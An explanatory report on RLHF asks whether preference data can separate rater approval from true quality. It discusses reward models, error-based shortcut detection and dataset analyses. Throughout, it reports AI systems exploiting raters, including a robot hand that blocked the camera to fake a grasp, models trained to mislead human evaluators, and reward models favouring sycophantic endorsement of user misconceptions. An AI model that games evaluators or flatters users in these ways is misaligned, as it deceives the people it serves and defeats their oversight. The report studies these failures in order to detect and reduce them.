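# Rater Approval and Actual Quality in Human Feedback Training: Can the Data Tell Them Apart?

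## What are approval and quality in human feedback training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good result but people can recognise one. People compare outputs, their choices become training data, and the model learns to produce more of what they chose. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it on their chat models. Developers want good outputs, but the training rewards outputs that people approve of. An output often has both properties or neither, but it can have one without the other.

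An early example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind. People judged short video clips of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the judges into thinking it was grasping it. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. It explained more generally that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

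A *rater* is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose judgements become training labels. *Approval* is the judgement a rater gives an output under the conditions of data collection, with limited time, information and skill. *Quality* is how good the output is by the standard the developers intend, whether or not a rater can tell. Raters approved of the false grasp even though it had no quality. The white lines changed their approval by changing what they could see, but did not make a hand hovering in front of an object any more useful.

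For some tasks, such as writing jokes that the raters find funny, approval is nearly the same as quality. The distinction matters much more when a rater can miss a fact, such as whether a program runs or whether a summary gets the events right. Even for jokes, the data show only what particular raters approved of. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, says that the models were aligned to one set of raters' preferences, which the instructions and the paid setting had influenced. It does not claim that these raters were the right source of preferences.

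### From comparisons to a policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure behind the robot experiments. First, a rater compares two outputs and picks the better one. In those experiments the outputs were clips of one or two seconds, and the contractors who rated them took three to five seconds per comparison on average. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same procedure to language. Its raters read a Reddit post and chose between two summaries of it.

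People are too slow and too expensive to judge every output that a model produces during training. The next step therefore puts a *reward model* in their place, which is a model trained on raters' judgements to score new outputs. The usual way to fit one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a pair of scores into a prediction about the rater's choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

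Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two outputs, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater picks A. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

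Suppose that A is a fluent summary with one factual error, B is a clumsy but correct summary, and 73 out of 100 hurried raters pick A. The formula reproduces this split when A's score is about one point higher than B's, since $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. If the raters instead have time to check the facts and 73 of them pick B, the formula puts A about one point *below* B, even though the summaries haven't changed. Accuracy affects the scores only by affecting which summary raters choose.

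The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the canonical implementation of a reward model, and *PrefMoE* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from noisy preferences, still starts from the same formula. The standard reading of the formula is that each output has a hidden strength, which the observed choices reflect imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is far better. Half of those random answers would still pick the favoured option, so its predicted probability can never exceed 95%.

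That is a sensible way to treat random slips, which average out with enough data. The mistake about the robot hand was different, because anyone watching from that camera angle was liable to make it every time the hand took up that position. This is a *systematic rater error*, a mistake that raters make in a predictable pattern, so that a model can learn it. The formula can't distinguish such an error from a real preference, so a hundred more comparisons from the same camera would only have made the reward model more confident that the hand was doing well.

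In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the *policy*, the model that produces the outputs, to score well on the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained their policy on a reward with two terms:

$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \left[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x) \right]$$

The reward model gives output $y$ for input $x$ the score $r(x,y)$. The second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for making an output much more likely than the original model $\rho$ did, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs, refit the reward model and repeat the process.

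### Three rewards and two gaps

At least three different things in this procedure could go by the name of "the reward". Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave each its own symbol, as groundwork for an experiment on what training for approval does to a model:

- The *oracle reward*, $R^*$, represents what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer or a working program. This is quality.
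- The *human reward*, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the rating that individual people give, typically under time pressure. This is approval.
- The *training reward*, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that the policy learns to raise, usually the output of a reward model.

Wen and colleagues note that the oracle reward typically comes from experts with no time limit, sometimes several together, and that it costs too much for large-scale training. It is a *reference judgement*, meaning a judgement of quality that is more reliable than the training label but can still be wrong.

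The three rewards can differ in two places. One is between the reward model and the raters, and developers can detect this gap by going back to the raters. Stiennon and colleagues did this by training policies against an early reward model, some much more heavily than others, and asking raters to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training the raters' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with them. The researchers also found a smaller discrepancy in a finished reward model, which was biased towards length. When raters had improved a summary with a minimal edit that also shortened it, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, whereas other people chose it 76.4% of the time.

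Both of these findings use raters' judgments as the standard, and researchers can collect those judgments. Fresh labels can also narrow the gap. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts and kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed. Raters preferred its summaries 71% of the time to those of a policy whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs.

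The other gap is between raters' judgements and quality. Ziegler and colleagues found it in the same summarisers, which had learned to copy whole sentences from the source text while skipping irrelevant openings. Raters significantly preferred these summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers suggested two reasons. Their instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention penalising copying. Some raters also seem to have used copying as a quick check for accuracy, since a sentence copied from the source is unlikely to misstate it.

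Asking the raters again does not help, because raters who work in the same way under the same conditions will approve of the same summaries. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who had trained it. A good result would show that the model fits the raters' judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what the developers care about. Ziegler and colleagues found the problem because they also checked the summaries themselves. Stiennon and colleagues later described the summaries as "high-quality according to the labelers, but fairly low-quality according to the researchers". The agreement figures fit that description. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the raters 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

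Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with the raters, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. With this support, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. But the project's goal was to produce summaries that were as good as possible in the researchers' own judgement, so an error they shared with the raters would count as agreement. This is a minor worry for a summary of a short post, but researchers may be no better placed than raters to judge a long program or a scientific argument. Stiennon and colleagues themselves noted that it is particularly hard to establish whether a system does what its designers intended on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate.

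The rest of this report is about the gap between what raters approve of and actual quality. The gap between the reward model and the raters can do great damage, but more of the usual rater feedback reveals it and helps to close it.

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure, and it can exploit either gap. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference text, which scored well with barely readable summaries. They regard hacking that exploits only the training reward as less harmful, because anyone who reads such a summary can reject it. The robot hand is also an example of reward hacking, but there the rater's judgment was mistaken, so it could not serve as a safeguard.

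*Sycophancy* means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Wen and colleagues list sycophantic answers, along with assertive and verbose ones, among the flawed outputs that people tend to approve. Sycophancy is therefore mainly part of the gap between rater approval and quality. If raters favour answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, a reward model that gives such answers high scores accurately reflects the raters' preferences. If the model rewards agreement more strongly than the raters do, the excess is part of the gap between the reward model and the raters, and new ratings would reveal it.

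### Birds, backgrounds and shortcuts

Other areas of machine learning have a similar problem: a model learns a feature that goes along with the right answer instead of the answer itself. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe *spurious correlations* as misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold. To study them, they built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can get most of the answers right from the background alone. A model with standard training averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures, but reached only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

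The training set has 4,795 pictures, and its smallest group consists of 56 waterbirds on land. These 56 make the problem tractable because a model that relies on background will mislabel them, unless it has memorised the individual pictures. Methods that search for shortcuts in a model's errors rely on examples like these. Bird and background have an *imperfect correlation* in this dataset, meaning that they usually go together, but some training examples separate them and are labelled according to the intended feature, the bird. Much of the field assumes this kind of correlation. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) include it in their formal definition, in which the same misleading attribute occurs with more than one label.

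Removing the 56 pictures and the landbirds on water would leave *complete confounding*, where two features go together in every training example, so no example shows which one the label follows. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both get every picture right. Testing them on more pictures from the same source does not help, because they agree there as well. Which classifier training produces depends on the learning method, and standard training tends to settle on the most salient feature. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to decide between them. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, make the same distinction between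 incomplete and complete spurious correlations, and say that in the complete case the correct generalisation is "fundamentally underspecified".

In human feedback, the intended feature is quality, but a model might learn approval instead. Many comparisons are *agreeing cases*, in which the output that looks better to the rater is also better, and these fit both features equally well. The counterpart of a cow in the desert is a *conflict case*, in which the output that looks better to the rater is actually worse. The robot hand example included conflict cases, but the raters were fooled, so the labels favoured the worse output. A conflict case can teach a model to favour quality over approval only if its label favours the better output. Do the data from human feedback contain such cases, and if not, can anything else in the data be used to tell approval and quality apart?

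## What does error-based shortcut detection find in preference data?

*Error-based shortcut detection* searches for conflict cases by training a model, collecting the training examples it gets wrong and looking for a shortcut in them. Ye and colleagues class such methods as "identification then mitigation". The approach is attractive because nobody has to mark which training examples break the shortcut. Just as a model that relies on background mislabels waterbirds on land, a reward model that has learned approval should make mistakes on outputs that look good but are bad. But a choice counts as a mistake only if it differs from the label, and raters supply the labels in preference data.

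### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple version with two stages. They first train an ordinary model on all the examples but stop early. By that point the model has usually learned the easy pattern, such as land behind landbirds, but has not yet memorised the exceptions. They then collect its mistakes on the training data in an error set:

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat{f}_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

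Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label and $\hat{f}_{\text{id}}$ is the first model. The set contains every example where the model's answer differs from the label, so the label is the definition's only standard of correctness.

In the second stage they train a new model on the same data, but multiply the loss on every example in the error set by a factor $\lambda$:

$$J = \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

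The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model fits one example. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues ran the first stage for 60 passes through the data and set $\lambda$ to 100. Each picture the first model got wrong therefore counted as much as 100 it got right.

*Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on group robustness, lists the size of each group in the training set. Combining those sizes with the rates that Liu and colleagues report gives the approximate make-up of the error set:

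| Group | Training pictures | Pictures in the error set (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 |

The method caught about seven-eighths of the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training pictures but 19% of the error set. But more than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds are rare in the training data. These pictures still helped, since accuracy on the worst group fell by six percentage points without them. An error set therefore mixes exceptions to the shortcut with other examples that were hard for the first model.

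Accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 86.7%. A method by Sagawa and colleagues that uses the background label of every training picture reached 91.4%. Later methods have reached about the same accuracy without background labels in training. A comparison in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) lists about 91% for the best of these methods and 83.8% for Just Train Twice.

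Just Train Twice does need such labels for validation. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and the weight by checking accuracy on the worst group in a separate set of 1,199 pictures with known backgrounds. When they used average accuracy instead, the worst group scored only 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A tenth of the validation set was enough to restore the result, so few pictures need background labels. But somebody must already suspect that the model relies on the background, and the bird labels in the validation set must be correct.

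### Which examples the method needs

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used a similar idea, training two networks side by side. The first network's loss function exaggerates whatever is easy to learn, so it learns the shortcut. The second network's training gives most weight to examples on which the first network's loss is high compared with the second's. In a test on images of coloured digits, 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4% on test images that had every combination of digit and colour in equal numbers.

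Nam and colleagues assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature and that the training data includes examples that conflict with the shortcut. They define a conflicting example as one where the shortcut's answer differs from the label.

Another of their experiments shows how much the results depend on the label. They trained ordinary networks on images in which digit and colour nearly always went together. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on the balanced test images because they had relied on colour, while those trained to name the colour scored almost 100%. A digit in an unusual colour is an exception to the colour rule when the label is the digit, but to the digit rule when the label is the colour.

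Error-based detection therefore works when the examples that separate the two features are labelled according to the *intended* feature. Waterbirds meets this condition because its labels follow the bird. In preference data, the rater determines the label, and the rater's judgement is itself in doubt.

### A thousand comparisons

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons and two candidate reward models. The *approval model* always favours the output that looks better to the rater, and the *quality model* always favours the output that is better. Real reward models fall between these extremes. A model makes an error when its choice differs from the label.

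| Training data | Approval model's errors | Quality model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agreeing cases | 0 | 0 |
| 900 agreeing cases and 100 conflict cases, with raters fooled in all 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The same 1,000 comparisons, with 5% of labels flipped at random | 50 | 140 |
| 900 agreeing cases, 100 conflict cases with fooled raters, and 50 more conflict cases with reference labels | 50 | 100 |

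When all 1,000 comparisons are agreeing cases, both models fit the labels perfectly. Their error sets are empty, so training again would only repeat the first round. A real model whose training stopped early would still make some errors, but on comparisons that are hard for some other reason. The labels on those comparisons fit approval and quality equally well, so giving them extra weight would not favor either one.

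Now suppose that 100 of the comparisons are between a confident answer with a factual error and a hesitant answer that is correct, and that hurried raters choose the confident answer every time. The approval model still makes no errors. The quality model makes 100, all in comparisons where it chose the better answer. If the developer gives those errors a weight of 100, the quality model's weighted error rate rises from 10% to about 92% (10,000 out of 10,900). The second round of training would push it strongly towards predicting approval.

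The same thing happens to a model that has learned a little of both. In these conflict cases, a model's choice counts as an error exactly when it chooses the better answer. If it chooses the better answer in 40 of the 100 cases, those 40 go into the error set, and the second round trains it to choose the worse answer in them. The approval model chose the worse answer in all 100 cases, but none of those mistakes appears in its error set.

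### Random slips and reference labels

Raters also slip at random, so suppose that 5% of the labels flip. The approval model now makes 50 errors. On average, 45 are agreeing cases in which the label favours the output that both looks worse and is worse. The other five are conflict cases in which the slip produces the right answer. Random slips hit both kinds of comparison equally often, so the errors have the same nine-to-one ratio as the data as a whole. A developer looking for the missing conflict cases would therefore do no better by searching the errors than by sampling the data at random.

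More weight on these errors does not help the quality model to win. A third rule, which always picks the output that looks *worse*, gets all 50 of them right and the other 950 comparisons wrong. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the 50 errors, the weighted totals are:

- Approval model: $50\lambda$
- Quality model: $45\lambda + 95$
- Reversed approval: $950$

The approval model has the lowest total when the weight is below 19, and reversed approval has the lowest when it is above 19. At 19, all three tie at 950. The quality model never has a lower total than both of the others at any weight.

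A large network is likely to memorise the flipped labels rather than learn a reversed rule. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports this on a synthetic dataset with random label noise, where Just Train Twice put most of its extra weight on mislabelled points and the second model memorised them. Jo and colleagues found that label noise also harmed AFR, a method that gives more weight to examples with high loss. On Waterbirds, flipping 10% of the training labels cut AFR's accuracy on the worst group from 88.3% to 58.7%.

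*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* guards against random noise by allowing extra weight only on groups that a simple feature picks out. Randomly mislabelled examples share no such feature, so they do not form a group. But when raters are fooled, the confident wrong answers they approve may well share simple features, such as tone. To a model that judged them correctly, these answers would look like a group with high loss, which the method is designed to emphasise.

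The last row of the table drops the random slips and adds 50 conflict cases labelled by an expert reference judgement. The approval model gets exactly these 50 wrong. Ordinary training would still lean towards the approval model, because it makes 50 errors and the quality model makes 100. But the quality model fits better once the approval model's errors have a weight above 2. At a weight of 100, the weighted error totals are 5,000 for approval and 100 for quality.

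A developer who picked out those 50 comparisons for experts already knows which ones they are and could give them extra weight without searching for errors. The search is more useful when nobody knows which comparisons are conflict cases. If the developer sent 500 random comparisons to the experts and a tenth were conflict cases, the approval model's errors would identify about 50 of the 500, but only because the experts had already supplied the right labels.

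Developers can also create comparisons that separate a particular bias from the label. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that keeps the response the rater preferred and changes the rejected one just enough to add a suspected bias, such as padding. The padded response is still labeled "rejected", so further training on such pairs teaches the reward model not to favor padding.

This works for a bias that somebody has identified and can write into a response, but it relies on the original choice being right. If the rater preferred an answer with a hidden factual error, the rewritten pair would set that answer against a padded version of the correct one, with the wrong answer still labelled as better. The new data would correct the reward model's bias towards padding but not the factual mistake.

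### Why fooled raters are not complete confounding

"Complete confounding" describes the 1,000 agreeing cases, because approval and quality never differ in them. When raters are fooled 100 times, the two features differ in those 100 comparisons, so the term no longer applies. The approval model still makes no errors, because the label follows approval every time.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of failure that match these two situations. In an *underspecified* failure, the training data do not contain enough information to choose between the intended feature and a shortcut. In a *structural* failure, the model that best fits the data has to use the unwanted feature. They give the example of a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had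 drawn around lesions they believed to be cancerous. The ink improved predictions on the training data because it reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have used information not in the image. But the ink would not be there when the model had to help with the diagnosis.

The number of reference labels a developer needs depends on whether raters have been fooled in the existing data. If approval and quality agree in all 1,000 existing cases, one correctly labeled case where they conflict is enough to favor quality, as with the cow in the desert. If raters have been fooled 100 times, adding that one label gives approval one error and quality 100. The developer would have to collect more than 100 such labels, or give them more weight than the raters' labels.

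More cases in which rater approval and actual quality agree do not help distinguish between them. When the two conflict and raters are fooled, additional cases strengthen the evidence for approval, as more clips from the same camera would have done with the robot hand.

D'Amour and colleagues also suggest diagnosing underspecification by training the same model several times from different random starting points. If the data do not determine which feature to use, models that do equally well on ordinary test data may behave very differently on cases that separate the features. If the data favour the unwanted feature, the models should all have the same defect. A developer could try this with reward models, and disagreement between them would suggest that the ratings did not fully determine what the models learned. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because training can settle on the same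 easy feature every time even when the data do not require it.

Research on reward models often describes both situations as spurious correlations. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists response length and sycophancy among the spurious correlations that reward models exploit. The overview of earlier work in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes attributes that predict the labels without tracking the quality of a response. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they can make preference data seem more like Waterbirds than it is. If raters reliably prefer flattering answers, flattery helps produce the labels, and the labels contain no counterexamples.

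Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like, and error-based detection is better suited to finding that excess. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly reward models and people favour particular features. The skew towards length was 60.1% in the reward models and 33.7% in people. Further training on constructed counterexamples reduced the models' skew to 45.2%. Cases where a model disagrees with human labels can help expose the original difference of about 26 points, but they cannot show whether people's own skew reflects a sensible preference for thorough answers or a habit of mistaking length for thoroughness.

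### What if a few raters are careful?

On many tasks, some raters know the subject or take the time to check. Their labels on conflict cases favour the better output, which would make preference data more like Waterbirds. The case against error-based detection has so far rested on the assumption that every rater is fooled, which is too pessimistic for these tasks.

The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Suppose that one rater in five is careful and each comparison goes to one rater. Of the 100 conflict cases, 20 now have a label that favours the better output. If raters make no random slips, those 20 are the approval model's only errors. Any weight above 4 on those 20 cases makes the quality model fit best.

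The advantage remains when 5% of labels are flipped at random. The approval model's error set then contains 45 mislabelled agreeing cases and 23 conflict cases whose labels favour quality. Weighting each case in this set by between about 3.4 and 19 makes quality fit the data better than both approval and reversed approval. The method works with careful raters, but not with random slips alone, because careful raters' disagreements with approval are concentrated in the conflict cases. With such raters, the developer's preference data are imperfectly correlated, and reweighting could in principle recover quality.

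The weight is hard to choose. Liu and colleagues chose theirs using correctly labelled validation pictures from each group. If the developer's validation labels come from the same pool of raters, they will favour approval in 77 of every 100 conflict cases, so tuning for accuracy on those cases would select for approval. To tune for quality, the developer needs validation cases with reference labels.

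The developer also cannot tell from the error set whether the minority is right. Suppose instead that one rater in five holds a misconception that the others do not. Those raters would also produce a cluster of labels that the approval model gets wrong, and giving the cluster extra weight would teach the new model their misconception. In the earlier example of two summaries, 27 out of 100 hurried raters chose the clumsy but accurate one. Some of them may have noticed the factual error in the other summary and others may dislike polished prose, but they all gave the same label.

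Jo and colleagues ran an experiment on Waterbirds that resembles a dataset with only a few careful raters. They flipped labels only in the two minority groups, where the bird doesn't match the background. The task has two classes, so flipping the label of a waterbird on land changes it to "landbird", which matches the background. At a noise rate of 60%, most of the pictures that could separate bird from background therefore have labels that match the background.

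They tested a method that corrects suspicious labels by comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy on the worst group fell from 88.1% at 10% noise to 7.5% at 60%, where their own method still reached 78.3%. Their method gives more weight to training pictures that resemble validation pictures from the minority groups, which have correct labels and known backgrounds. One careful rater in five would correspond to 80% noise, beyond the range they tested. Noise of 100% would match the invented data with fooled raters, and the minority groups would contain no correctly labelled training pictures to emphasise.

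A small, reliable set of labels can also protect against ordinary label noise. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the data being reweighted were randomly flipped. The target set that guided the reweighting stayed clean, and the paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of that set.

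Some ways of cleaning preference data would remove the careful minority's judgments. Suppose that five raters judge each comparison and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. If one rater in five is careful, careful raters will form a majority in only about 6 of the 100 conflict cases, whereas using a single rater per comparison would have given 20 correct labels. Majority voting also almost eliminates random slips, leaving about one wrong label in 900 agreeing cases. A developer who hopes to learn from careful raters should therefore keep the individual votes and record who cast them.

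## How far do existing preference datasets separate the two?

Public preference datasets typically record which response raters preferred, but not a separate judgment of which was better. Anyone who wants to count the cases where the two conflict has to add that judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) does this for one defect, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong.

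Their grader, a language model, first judges whether each of the user's claims is valid, then sorts the response into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement. It flags responses that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The researchers ran it on three datasets, keeping only conversations in which the user makes a claim. In Chatbot Arena, users of an open platform vote between two models' answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four responses, which the researchers split into pairs.

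In most pairs, both responses wrongly agree or neither does. The table shows the remaining pairs, in which only one response does. Its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Only the preferred response wrongly agrees | Only the rejected response wrongly agrees | Share of these pairs won by wrong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
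| HH-RLHF | 18,064 | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

In 13% to 20% of the comparisons, therefore, only one of the two responses wrongly agrees with the user, and raters preferred that response almost exactly half the time. A reward model that always favoured wrong agreement would make about 1,100 errors in Chatbot Arena alone. For this one cue, the data are more like Waterbirds than the cows and camels because they contain many counterexamples, so searching through the model's errors could expose the shortcut.

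However, those 1,100 labels contradict only the rule that the agreeing answer wins, not the rule that the answer the rater approves of wins, because a rater who rejects a flattering answer disapproves of it. In these pairs, approval and quality favor the same answer. The pairs where they conflict are among the others, about 1,400 in Chatbot Arena, where the rater preferred the response that wrongly agrees. In those conflicts, the label matches approval rather than quality, as it did with the robot hand.

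Some of those 1,400 may not be conflict cases. A response can endorse a small mistake and still be the more useful of the two, and a rater who noticed the mistake and took it into account was not fooled. The grader also makes errors. It matched the researchers' majority verdict on 92% of 299 examples, but when two other models regraded pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, any two of the three graders agreed on only 71% to 78% of responses. Random errors in the flags would move the split closer to 50/50, so raters may favour one side more strongly than the table shows.

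Raters did better when the error was one they would dislike. In Chatbot Arena pairs where only one response wrongly *challenged* a valid claim, the other response won 74% of the time. This would be expected if raters judge partly by whether a response supports them, because an unjustified challenge is both wrong and unpleasant, so approval and quality favor the same response.

Much of the preference for agreement is also harmless in itself. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost, by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. In most of these cases approval and quality coincide, because endorsing a true claim is both pleasing and correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model can still learn from such data that agreement in general earns reward.

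The results for false claims varied widely between datasets. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their prompts as well as their raters, so these differences can't be attributed to rating methods alone. They do show that no single figure describes how raters respond to flattery.

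### What the labels reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked which features of a response predict that it will win. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

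$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if response A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B has more and $0$ if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters reward the feature, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out comparisons. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

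No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though authoritativeness overtook it in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win. The weights are added together, so when one response matches the user's beliefs and the other is more truthful, the two effects oppose each other. If both weights were 0.24, which corresponds to 56%, they would cancel and the two responses would be equally likely to win.

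Sharma and colleagues could estimate separate weights for truthfulness and for matching the user's beliefs because some responses in the data match those beliefs without being more truthful, and others are more truthful without matching them. This is good evidence that the two cues are not completely confounded. But GPT-4 judged which responses were more truthful by reading them. If a false response convinced both GPT-4 and the rater, it would count as a truthful answer that the rater was right to prefer. The regression therefore shows which visible features raters favor, but it does not measure quality that neither GPT-4 nor the raters could detect.

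In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used cases with a known answer: 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each one, they compared a response that endorsed the misconception with responses that corrected it. To make the endorsements persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a preference model (their term for a reward model) scored highest.

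The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an endorsement of the user's misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the endorsement came with supporting detail and the correction did not. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

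Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each response endorsing a misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so vanity can't explain their choices. Some could not tell which response was right, which is more worrying for data collection than ordinary flattery would be.

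The experiment shows that persuasive conflict cases exist and that labels on some of them favour the wrong answer. It can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because the researchers searched for the most persuasive wrong answers they could find. They describe the dataset as a proof of concept and warn that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true.

### Errors that raters miss

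Raters may also miss errors in responses that contain no flattery. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied this with summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less.

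That could mean that people just care less about facts than about getting an answer. To find out whether people were also missing errors, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, without telling the raters. They then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and misrepresentations than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive outputs.

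Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in outputs written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The hesitant tone seems to have made more accurate answers look less accurate.

This is a systematic rater error. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. That correlation alone proves little, since the confident tone of good answers may be justified, but the researchers' own checks show that raters' trust was partly misplaced. Those checks are an imperfect reference, because the researchers knew what they were testing and do not claim that their judgements were unbiased. They also excluded refusals, which were much more common among the cautious outputs.

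Hosking and colleagues used absolute scores, so their results don't show how many conflict cases a training set contains. But they suggest that the conflict cases in the earlier invented example, where confidence beat accuracy, are realistic.

### Labels that a reward model rejects

A reward model can still disagree with many of the preference labels it was trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined a small open-source reward model that OpenAssistant had trained partly on HH-RLHF. On 26% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, the model scored the rejected response higher than the one the human chose. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance" because they treat the human label as the standard.

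These pairs are exactly what error-based detection would collect. The researchers also had GPT-4-turbo mark each response as helpful or harmless, which gave a second opinion on the labels. They grouped the pairs by how the reward model had scored them before and after training on HH-RLHF:

| Reward model's choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the label before and after | 48% | 86% |
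| Matched it only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched it only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched it | 18% | 34% |

When these figures are weighted by group size, GPT-4-turbo agrees with the human label on roughly 38% of the reward model's errors and 82% of the other pairs. A second round of training that emphasised the errors would therefore push the new model towards labels that GPT-4-turbo mostly disagrees with.

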